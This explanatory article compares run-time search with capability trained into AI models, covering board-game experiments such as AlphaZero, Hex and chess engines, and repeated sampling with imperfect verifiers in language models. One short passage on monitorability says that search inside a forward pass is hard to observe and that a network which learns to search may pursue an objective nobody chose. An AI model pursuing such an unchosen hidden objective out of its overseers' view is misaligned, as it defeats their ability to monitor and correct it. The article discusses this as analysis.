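# Search at run time or capability trained into the model: which will competition favour?

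## Where a system can do its searching

An artificial intelligence system uses computing power at two stages. Before release, developers use a large amount once to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a neural network does with its input. This is called training compute. After release, the system uses a little more to answer each question. This is called inference compute or, in many papers, test-time compute. To some extent one can replace the other. A company that wants better answers can train a stronger model, or it can keep the model it has and do more work on each question, for example by generating a hundred answers and keeping the best. Nobody has settled how far this substitution can go, or whether competition between AI companies will favour stronger models or more work on each question.

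Much of the extra work on a question takes the form of search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a searching system as one that looks through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program does this when it plays out sequences of moves and picks the one with the best evaluation. Training is also a search, because the training algorithm moves through possible weights towards settings that score well. The trained network, however, need not search at all. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a bottle cap, which a designer found by looking through possible tools for one that keeps water in, but which runs no procedure itself.

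The choice is largely about when the system does the work. *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, calls a system "direct" if it works out its response on the spot, and "amortised" if it has learned from many solved examples to go straight from a situation to an answer. Collecting the examples and learning from them takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over every later use, and each use takes little computation. Trained-in capability is skill of this second kind, stored in the weights so that the model needs less search to reach the same result.

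### One task in four places

A verifier is anything that scores or checks a candidate answer. If the task is to write a function that merges overlapping bookings in a list, the verifier could be twenty automatic tests, each consisting of a list of bookings and the correct result. Programs that check mathematical proofs are also verifiers, as are neural networks trained to score answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates verifiers that judge only the final answer, as the twenty tests do, from verifiers that judge each step on the way to it.

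Verifiers make mistakes. In an example from V and colleagues, a simple rule may reject "120 minutes" where the answer key has "2 hours". A function can also pass twenty tests and fail a twenty-first. But tests take almost no compute to run, and a failed attempt does no harm. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, identifies tasks with these two properties as the ones where a system can usefully make a very large number of attempts.

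The most visible place to search is outside the model. An engineer writes an ordinary program, the outer loop, that asks the model for candidates, scores them and decides what to try next. In the simplest version, repeated sampling, the loop requests a hundred versions of the function, runs the tests on each and returns one that passes. It can also send the error messages back to the model and ask for a correction. Or it can build a tree, keeping the most promising half-written functions, requesting several continuations of each and dropping the weak ones. Where no tests exist, the loop can vote by returning the most common answer. Voting suits problems with short numerical answers, but two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the loop would first need a way to check whether they do the same thing.

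Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, put all such methods into one expression:

$$y \sim M(\cdot \mid q, g, \phi)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $g$ is the model that generates text, $\phi$ stands for extras such as a verifier and the number of samples allowed, $M$ is the search strategy, and $y$ is the answer. In an outer loop, $M$ is source code that one person wrote and another can read. The loop can log every candidate, every test result and every decision to continue or stop, but a reader cannot tell from the log why the model generated those candidates. Such a loop often sits inside a harness, the program around a model that supplies its tools, memory and control flow.

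The model can also search in the text it writes. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes one forward pass, a run of the input through the network. Each new token is added to the input, so later passes can use everything written so far. A chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can therefore serve as scratch paper. For the booking task, the model might propose sorting by start time, trace the third test by hand, find that two bookings which meet at noon come out separate, and go back to change a comparison. The outer loop also proposes, checks and revises, but it can generate its hundred samples at the same time, whereas a chain of thought does everything in sequence in one stretch of text.

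A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to use a long chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Engineers choose the tasks and rewards, and the model develops habits of checking and backtracking during training, without anyone writing a search procedure for it. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this makes long chain of thought an odd member of their list of methods, because sampling, tree search and repeated correction are procedures that someone applies to an existing model, while long chain of thought mostly describes a kind of model. An engineer running a sampling loop sets the budget, say at a hundred samples, but a reasoning model can itself vary the length of its reasoning with the difficulty of the problem, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls internal scaling.

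When a network writes a chain of thought, the text is the only record that remains, provided the developer keeps it. It is in ordinary language and often easy to follow, but it is a weaker record than a loop's log. The loop acts only on the scores in its log, while the network also computes a great deal between words, so the text may leave out something that shaped the answer.

Search could also happen in that computation between words. In a forward pass, the input goes through a stack of layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers into new ones. A network could in principle use those numbers to represent several ways of merging bookings, discard the ones that fail when two bookings touch, and settle on a method before it emits its first token. Training would have produced the procedure, as it does for chain of thought, but the search would generate no text. An operator can save the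 numbers, but interpreting them is much harder and is the subject of a research field.

People disagree about how much search fits into a forward pass. The Conjecture essay argues that ordinary networks make powerful internal search difficult because the pass has a fixed length and no support for looping or branching. A reader commented on the essay that nobody really knows what architecture such a search requires. Looped transformers loosen the limit on length by applying the same layers several times within one pass. Other designs let a model carry its reasoning forward as lists of numbers without turning it into words, which creates a problem for outer loops. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) starts from this problem. Repeated sampling gets its variety by drawing tokens at random, so it does not carry over to reasoning without tokens.

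Finally, the model may answer directly. Functions that merge intervals are common in published code, and a model trained on that code can produce the standard solution token by token without comparing alternatives. The searching happened earlier, when the training algorithm searched for weights and the programmers whose code went into the training data searched for programs that worked. Engineers wrote the training algorithm, but it adjusts weights and contains nothing about calendars. For this question, the record consists of the function and its test results.

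Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure, which its inputs and outputs do not reveal. A tester who gets a correct function back at once cannot tell whether the network searched for it internally or produced it directly.

### Mixtures, and moving work from one place to another

These four places lie on a scale from procedures written entirely in source code to skill held entirely in the weights, and working systems use several at once. A coding agent may run tests in a loop, write a chain of thought between runs, do an unknown amount of hidden work on each token, and produce most of the routine code directly. Google's Gemini Deep Think, according to Xia and colleagues, combines parallel sampling with long chain of thought. Go programs have long combined a hand-written tree search with a trained network that guides it.

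Developers can also shift work from run time into training, mainly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger or slower system so that it reproduces them with less computation. Suppose a loop generates a hundred samples for each of ten thousand programming tasks. A developer keeps the functions that pass their tests and trains a model on them, and the new model needs fewer samples to do as well. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero repeated this cycle. Search made the network's play stronger, training taught the network to predict the stronger play, and the improved network guided the next round of search.

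This makes compute harder to classify, because while the loop is generating those functions, the model runs just as it would for a customer, but does so to set another model's weights. Forethought therefore separates inference during training from inference at deployment. The sensible rule is to count any computation done to set weights as training compute, even when a model is answering questions at the time. The same verifier, here the twenty tests, can either filter candidates when the customer asks or supply the reward during training so that later models need less filtering.

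Developers can train even the outer loop's strategy into the model's weights. Xia and colleagues describe work on "native parallel thinking", in which developers train a model to write several lines of reasoning within one response and combine them, a job previously done by an engineer's loop.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when it pays to leave the searching until run time. Suppose a system faces $K$ different situations, each of which needs its own separate solution. Training has $P$ units of search effort to spend, measured in bits, where one bit halves the space of remaining possibilities. It can use $f(x)$ of them to produce a network that does $x$ units of searching for itself in each situation, and it has to spread the rest across all $K$. The best choice of $x$ is then

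$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{K} + x\right]$$

As $K$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays constant, so the model favours run-time search more as the work becomes more varied. Two of its assumptions favour that result. It assumes that a lesson from one situation is worthless in the next, although practice at sorting lists also helps with calendars. And apart from a ceiling on $x$, it ignores the expense of run-time effort, which recurs with every question. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the assumptions questionable. Engineers can also write the run-time search in source code instead of relying on training to produce it, leaving the network to supply only the judgements that guide it.

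### What it would mean to win

People who argue about whether search or training "wins" often mean different things by the word. One meaning is solving the most problems, regardless of cost. This is the natural standard when a single answer is very valuable, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, and a laboratory may gladly pay for a million attempts.

Another meaning is better results per dollar. Xia and colleagues measure efficiency as performance divided by the compute used to produce it, but this ratio can mislead. A method that solves 40% of tasks with one unit of compute scores higher than one that solves 90% with three units, yet a customer who needs working software would still want the second. It therefore helps to also look at how much each further unit of compute improves performance, or to compare how much compute different systems need to reach the same performance. The exchange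 rate makes the latter comparison. It is how many times more inference compute a system needs to keep performance equal after a given cut in training compute. If a model with a tenth of the training compute matched a larger model by using thirty times as much compute on each question, the exchange rate for that tenfold cut would be thirty.

Whether searching at run time takes less computation than training the capability into the model depends on how many questions people ask. Epoch AI distinguishes the computation for a single use from the total over a model's lifetime, which is the computation per use multiplied by the number of uses. It estimates that training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens of data takes about $6ND$ operations, and running it takes about $2N$ operations per token. A larger model therefore needs more computation at both stages, while a longer chain of thought adds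 none to training but adds some to every question.

Winning can also mean being what most people and companies use. Cost influences this heavily, but so do speed, convenience and what vendors choose to sell. Supporters of each approach could claim victory by their own standard if systems with an elaborate outer loop held every record in mathematics while models that answer directly handled nearly all everyday questions.

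Where a system searches matters for safety because it affects monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what it writes and does. People can inspect an outer loop's candidates and scores, and usually some of the reasoning in a chain of thought, but very little of what happens inside a forward pass. Programmers also choose the objective of a search they write, whereas a network that learns to search may pursue an objective that nobody chose.

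## Trading training for search in board games

Board games give the clearest measurements of how far training can replace search, because researchers can run the same trained network with a large search, a small search or none, and each game has a clear result. Most of this work builds on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game but no examples of good play, as described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

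### AlphaZero's training cycle

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a tree search that engineers wrote. The network takes a position $s$ and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$ that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before training, the weights are random, so these outputs are useless.

The search explores continuations by simulation. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree explored so far until it reaches a position outside it. There the program runs the network once, adds the position to the tree and carries the estimate $v$ back up, which updates the average for every move along the path. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, who built a later search of the same type, give the rule for choosing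 the path. At each position $s$, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{V(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $V(s,a)$ is the sum of the estimates from simulations that tried the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, $N(s)$ is the total number of simulations over all moves in the position, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well in simulations so far. The second favours moves the network rates as probable, but it shrinks as a move is simulated more often, so the search also tries moves it has explored less.

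During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move it played. Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 60% and a quiet pawn move 10%. Early simulations try the sacrifice, but the network rates the positions a few moves later as bad, so the sacrifice's average score falls and the search shifts to other moves. By the end, 600 of the 800 simulations may have started with the pawn move. The program converts these counts into new probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, in which the pawn move has 75%, and picks its move from them.

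When the game ends, its positions become training examples. With $z$ for the actual result, the training algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is now a different constant. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, so the pawn move's 10% rises towards 75%. The third keeps the weights small. Afterwards the network produces in one step some of what previously took 800 simulations to work out, and the next 800 simulations start from better guesses.

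Most of the hardware used to train AlphaZero ran search. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games using search and only 64 second-generation chips to adjust the weights.

AlphaZero still searched after training. With a minute per move, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. At the time, Stockfish scored positions with a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety. The AlphaZero network's more accurate evaluations more than made up for examining nearly 900 times fewer positions. The difference in compute was much smaller, because running the network once takes far more arithmetic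 than calculating a weighted sum. AlphaZero also ran on four AI chips, while Stockfish used 64 processor threads.

The type of search mattered too. Stockfish's alpha-beta search assumes best play by both sides, so one badly overrated position can decide its move. AlphaZero averages over all the positions it reaches after a move, and Silver and colleagues suggest that this tends to cancel out the network's errors.

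### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training replaces in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. The rules are simple and the board can be any size, so one set of experiments can cover easy and hard versions of the game.

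Jones wrote a fast version of AlphaZero and trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved copies during training, which gave 2,800 players, and these played about 700 million games against each other. The training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

The results are in Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the scale predicts that the stronger player will on average score

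$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. That comes to 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Elo only compares players, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones put it at perfect play, which was possible because another program, MoHex, plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. This is also why the experiments stop at that size.

For each board size, Jones found the best rating that any model reached with a given amount of training compute. As compute grows, this rating at first stays at the level of random play, then climbs by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase, and finally levels off at perfect play. Adding one to the board's side length multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

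On the climbing part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Jones notes that the same result comes from a simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with $k$ times as many draws wins with odds of $k$ to 1, which corresponds to 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, close to the measured 500. Perhaps a Hex player in effect has a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and the better strategy wins. Jones regards the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

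All these players used search trees of 64 positions, both in training and in play. On the 9×9 board, Jones then kept the weights fixed and varied the tree during play from a single position to 512. Larger trees made the same network much stronger. Jones could therefore ask which combinations of training and search reach the same rating, and found that each tenfold increase in training compute replaces about a fifteenfold amount of search. In symbols, at constant strength,

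$$C_{\text{search}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

because $\log_{10} 15$ is about 1.18. The exchange rate for a tenfold cut in training is therefore about 15.

Each tenfold increase in training replaces about 15 times as much search, so a hundredfold increase replaces about 15 × 15 = 225 times as much. If the network stays the same size, a player that needed a tree of 450 positions would then need only two. Almost no search is left to replace at that point, since a program with a tree of one position chooses its moves from the network's output alone. Further training can still make such a player stronger, but it can't reduce the compute it uses per move.

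Jones had expected that adding search during play would take much less compute than adding training, and was surprised that the two replaced each other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. The absolute amounts of compute support this. Jones capped training on the 9×9 board at $10^{17}$ operations. A network good enough for perfect play takes about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, so choosing one move with a 64-position tree takes about 32 million. A training run at the cap therefore uses as much compute as choosing three billion moves. In this sense Jones's original expectation was right, since for someone who will play only a few games, a fifteenfold increase in search adds almost no compute relative to a training run.

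The rate of 15 comes from one game on one board size, with search trees of at most 512 positions, and it would have to be measured separately for language models. Hex is also unusually well suited to both training and search, because the network trains on the same kind of position it later evaluates, and the search can calculate the exact result of each move.

### Search outside and inside one chess model

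Schultz and colleagues ran the experiment with models closer to language models. Their main model, MAV, has 2.7 billion weights and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but they trained it only on games written as text. Given a position and a move, it writes out the new position, the legal moves and an estimated chance of winning for each. For chess, it learned from about 54 billion move values calculated by Stockfish, so its weights already held the results of a great deal of search.

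When MAV plays without search, it chooses the move with the highest estimate. For external search, an outer loop runs a tree search like AlphaZero's and calls the model at most once per simulation. AlphaZero's search used exact rules to compute the position after each move, whereas MAV's external search relies on the model to predict that position too. When the model's output breaks the required format, the loop gives that branch a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it from then on.

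| Player | Estimated Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| MAV, no search | 2923 | |
| MAV, 100 simulations | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| MAV, 250 simulations | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| MAV, 500 simulations | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| MAV, 1,000 simulations | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| MAV, 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 729 seconds |
| Stockfish, strongest setting | 3474 | 2 seconds |

In chess, the first 100 simulations add only 65 points, compared with 244 in Connect Four and 171 in Hex. For Hex, the team had to bring back an exact rules program because they hadn't trained the final model well enough to keep track of the board. After the first 100 simulations, a tenfold increase adds about 170 points in chess, while Jones's figures imply something like 425 for Hex. This doesn't show that search is less useful in chess, because strong chess players draw so often that the differences between their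 ratings shrink, as Silver and colleagues point out.

For internal search, the team removed the outer loop. They wrote search trees out as text, in the order a program would visit the positions, and trained MAV further on a mixture of these trees and its original data. The prompt sets how many moves the model considers at each position and how many moves ahead it looks. The model writes out the tree, estimates the value of the positions at the ends, carries the best values back to the start and names a move, all in one call that takes many forward passes. In one position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out the replies to its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

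Playing strength rose steadily with the number of tokens, up to the largest trees the team tested, which had four moves at each position and looked two moves further ahead. This is an unusual kind of distillation, because the model learned both Stockfish's conclusions, as the original MAV had, and a procedure for reaching better ones. The procedure leaves a record, like a chain of thought, in a strict format that a program can check. In 99.6% of about 6,000 test positions, the tree had the shape specified in the prompt. That is good evidence that the model follows the format, but weaker evidence that the values in the tree determine its choice of move.

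Schultz and colleagues first gave the programs Elo ratings based only on games against each other. They then converted these to a public scale by fitting a line through several strengths of Stockfish, whose ratings came from a list for blitz, a fast form of chess. MAV with search took between 40 seconds and 12 minutes to choose a move, which is too slow for blitz, and the team warn that its converted ratings are inaccurate. The differences are more reliable on the team's own scale, where 2,000 simulations added 340 points.

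The results for internal search aren't directly comparable even with these. The team stopped the internal-search games as soon as one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. Its training trees hadn't included the quickest wins.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single processor thread 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 270 million weights to predict the values. To play, it estimates the value of each legal move and picks the highest,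 without examining any replies.

In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely.

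The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves all had an estimated chance of winning near 100%, the estimates did not show which led to checkmate soonest, and the network could switch from one plan to another. The team therefore used Stockfish to choose among the top five moves whenever all five scored above 99% and Stockfish also rated them as winning. The network thus earned its grandmaster rating with a little help from a search program in games it was already winning.

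Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between their network, Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| 270-million-weight transformer | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
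| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

Training had replaced a lot of search by this point. Leela's value network without search was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations, although the programs differ in so many ways that the comparison is rough. But search still helped the better network almost as much as the worse one, adding 440 points to Leela and 478 to AlphaZero. With a gap of 440 points, Leela's network without search would score about 7% against the complete program.

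The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but was 171 points weaker in the tournament. A likely reason is that a puzzle requires one short sequence of good moves, whereas a single mistake among dozens of moves can lose a game.

Larger networks did better, but with diminishing gains. Going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points in the tournament, and doubling the size from there added 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scale would close the gap to Stockfish. They also acknowledge that the transformers in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) play better at a similar size and with less compute, thanks to features specific to chess. One of these networks, CF-240M, can recognise a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out for a draw. Fortresses are hard for search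 because looking further ahead reveals no change.

### What open competition selected

Chess programs, usually called engines, have also competed in public for many years, and their developers can divide the work between network and search however they like. The best-known event is the Top Chess Engine Championship, which began in 2010 and decides its main title in a superfinal, now 100 games long. It is about as close as AI comes to a long-running open contest between trained capability and search.

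Leela, whose large network volunteers had trained on their own computers, beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the spring 2019 superfinal and 52.5 to 47.5 in another in early 2020. Stockfish regained the title in the summer of 2020 while still using its hand-made scoring of positions. By the autumn its developers had added a very small neural network that had learned to score positions. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can update the network's previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough for Stockfish to keep searching millions of positions. Leela has instead used larger networks and a search that visits far fewer positions.

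Stockfish has won every season's main title since. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026) reports its twelfth in a row, a 59–41 win in April 2026 over Reckless, a newcomer that had kept Leela out of the final. Leela has usually come close. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) lists its scores in the six previous superfinals, which it lost to Stockfish with between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. Another forum member pointed out that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the 2026 league stage, but Blass thought the games too few to count. Stockfish beat Leela again in November 2026, by 12.5 to 11.5 in the final of the championship's knockout cup.

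These margins depend on the openings the organisers choose. Programs this strong would draw nearly every game from a normal starting position, so the organisers make them begin from risky openings, which Chessdom describes as necessary for decisive results. Such openings seem to suit Stockfish. In the autumn 2020 superfinal, the score was level after about 50 games, and Stockfish pulled ahead as the openings became more lopsided because it turned good positions into wins more reliably.

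Hardware further complicates the comparison because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, Leela runs on graphics cards, and there is no agreed way to equate their computing power. In early 2020 the organisers provided 88 processor cores for programs like Stockfish and four graphics cards for programs like Leela. A different allocation could have changed some of the closer results.

Even so, no program without search has ever reached a superfinal, and no leading program still relies on hand-made scoring of positions. They all combine a trained network with search. The best size for the network is still in dispute, since a network that takes twice as long to run leaves time for about half as many positions. Stockfish's developers settle such questions by playing new versions against old ones. *Stockfish 19* (2026), their announcement of the latest release, reports a gain of up to 44 Elo over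 the previous version. They improved the main network and removed a second, smaller one that had performed badly in some positions. So training still brings improvements, provided the network stays fast.

Such a large search is effective in chess largely because of the game's rules. A short program can list the legal moves in any position and produce the next position with very little computation. The copies of Stockfish that Schultz and colleagues used examined between 350,000 and 700,000 positions a second on a single processor thread, or roughly one every two microseconds. MAV's external search took about 0.4 seconds per simulation, so each step was about 200,000 times slower, and it makes sense to put as much judgement as possible into each one.

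The rules are also exact, so errors don't build up as the search looks further ahead. MAV predicted the next position almost perfectly on ordinary boards and in 99.6% of cases on randomly generated ones. At 99.6% per move, it would predict a line of 20 moves correctly only about 92% of the time, while a program that applies the rules gets lines of any length right. With exact rules, the search can also identify checkmate with certainty. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, the championship allows programs to look up the result of perfect play in a precalculated table.

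Few tasks outside games let a search take steps that are so reliable and take so little compute. Schultz and colleagues, whose model had to learn even the rules of chess from data, say it remains an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation.

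## Trading training for repeated sampling in language models

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to search with a language model because it does not require scoring half-finished answers. The gain from extra samples is also easy to calculate, since it depends mainly on how often a single sample is right.

### The chance that one of many samples is right

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each try, and that the tries are independent. A single try fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

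$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each sample has probability $p = 0.02$ of being correct, 100 samples contain a correct answer about 87% of the time. If further training raises $p$ to 0.2, nine samples are enough for the same 87%. The tenfold rise in $p$ reduces the number of samples needed about elevenfold. These two factors stay close whenever $p$ is small, because the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to $1/p$.

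How much compute this saves depends on how the developers raised $p$. If they trained the same network on more data, each sample takes as much compute as before, and they keep the full elevenfold saving. If they trained a network three times as large, each sample takes three times the compute, so nine samples take as much as 27 from the old model and the saving shrinks to less than fourfold.

### Questions with almost no chance of success

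Because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, putting the average $p$ into the formula gives too high a result. For example, if a benchmark has one question with $p = 0.4$ and another that the model can never answer, the average is 0.2 and the formula gives 87% after nine samples. By then the model has almost certainly solved the first question but not the second, so the right figure is about 50%.

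Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when difficulty varies, calculating coverage from the average of $p$, the chance that a single sample is right, gives an upper bound. As $k$ grows, coverage levels off at the share of questions for which $p$ is above zero, but it can approach that level slowly. If the values of $p$ follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means many very hard questions. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples.

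*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Applying the formula to this average gives a 96% chance of solving a problem within ten tries. Using each problem's own success rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

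Those samples come from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers to each problem. With 10,000, the same model found a correct answer to all but two of the 128 problems. The results were much worse on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Google's small Gemma-2B model went from solving 0.02% of them with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000, a large relative gain, but far below the 86% it would have reached if all the problems had been equally hard. The eight models in the older Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. For such models, even 10,000 samples can't make up for the missing training on these problems.

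### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far the calculation has assumed that someone can recognise the right answer among the samples. Iyengar derives what happens when the verifier is unreliable. Let $\tau$ be the chance that it accepts a correct answer and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and suppose the loop returns a random choice from the accepted answers. The probability of returning a correct one is

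$$S_k=\frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^k\right],\qquad a=\tau p,\quad s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are right. More samples push the bracketed term towards 1 but leave $a/s$ unchanged, so the chance of success can never exceed $a/s$.

A small error rate in the tests matters a lot when correct answers are rare. Suppose the tests accept every correct function but also 1% of wrong ones. For the weaker of the two models from before, with $p = 0.02$, the chance of selecting a correct function after 100 samples falls from 87% to 64%, and no number of samples can raise it above 67%. The stronger model, with $p = 0.2$, still reaches 84% with nine samples and exceeds 67% with six. With perfect tests, the weaker model needed 100 samples to match nine from the stronger one, but with these tests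 it can't match even six, however many it takes.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They selected solutions using the tests from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, then checked those solutions with much more thorough tests. Solutions that passed the first tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, the passing solutions were right less often than the first attempt of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so even unlimited sampling would not have matched its accuracy. When Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted points for wrong solutions, the best number of samples was often five or fewer, and sometimes zero.

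Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling, and a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs removes it. Iyengar finds that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often than those from weaker models. Stronger models still do better overall because they write fewer wrong programs.

When answers can't be checked by running something, the system can take a vote among its samples, but voting stops helping early. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and a learned scoring model as ways to pick the answer, and the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick explain that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles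 on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among thousands of samples is almost always wrong.

Asking other language models to judge the answers has a similar weakness. According to Iyengar, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges, so a second judge often repeats the first one's mistake. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) analyse a simplified statistical model of judging and show that if the judge's scores are far enough from the truth, there is a best number of samples, beyond which errors increase. They also found such a number in experiments with language models on school mathematics.

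### A small model with many tries against a larger one

Repeated sampling attracted attention in 2024 because it let weaker models outperform stronger ones. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt. When Brown and colleagues gave it 250 attempts per bug, it fixed 56%, compared with 43% for the best system that made a single attempt. They used the same tests to select the fixes and to grade them, so the 56% is coverage, the share of bugs fixed by at least one attempt, rather than the share a user without those tests would get fixed.

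They also compared two sizes of Llama 3 at equal inference compute. With more samples, the 8-billion-weight model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-weight model on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

That comparison leaves out the compute that went into training. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes it. Suppose a developer makes a network $M$ times larger without changing the amount of training data. Both training and inference then take $M$ times the compute. Keeping the small network and spending the same total on inference allows it to use

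$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}(M-1)$$

times as much compute on each question, where the two $D$s are the numbers of tokens in training and in all later use. Snell and colleagues took $M$ to be about 14. If the model handles about a sixth as many tokens in use as it did in training, the small network can do about 260 times its normal work on each question. If it handles 22 times as many, the allowance drops to 16.

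The small model could revise its answers or search with the help of a learned scoring model. This generally beat the larger model on easy and medium mathematics questions, or when the model would be used little. The larger model was usually better on the hardest questions, or with heavy use. However, it answered each question only once, so the experiment did not test whether searching would have helped it too.

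A more extreme result came in 2025, when *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* reported that a model with one billion weights can outscore one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems when the search method suits the task. The best method depended heavily on the generator, the scoring model and the difficulty of the question. Comparing only the generators' sizes also leaves out the compute needed to train the scoring model.

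### Training a model that will make many attempts

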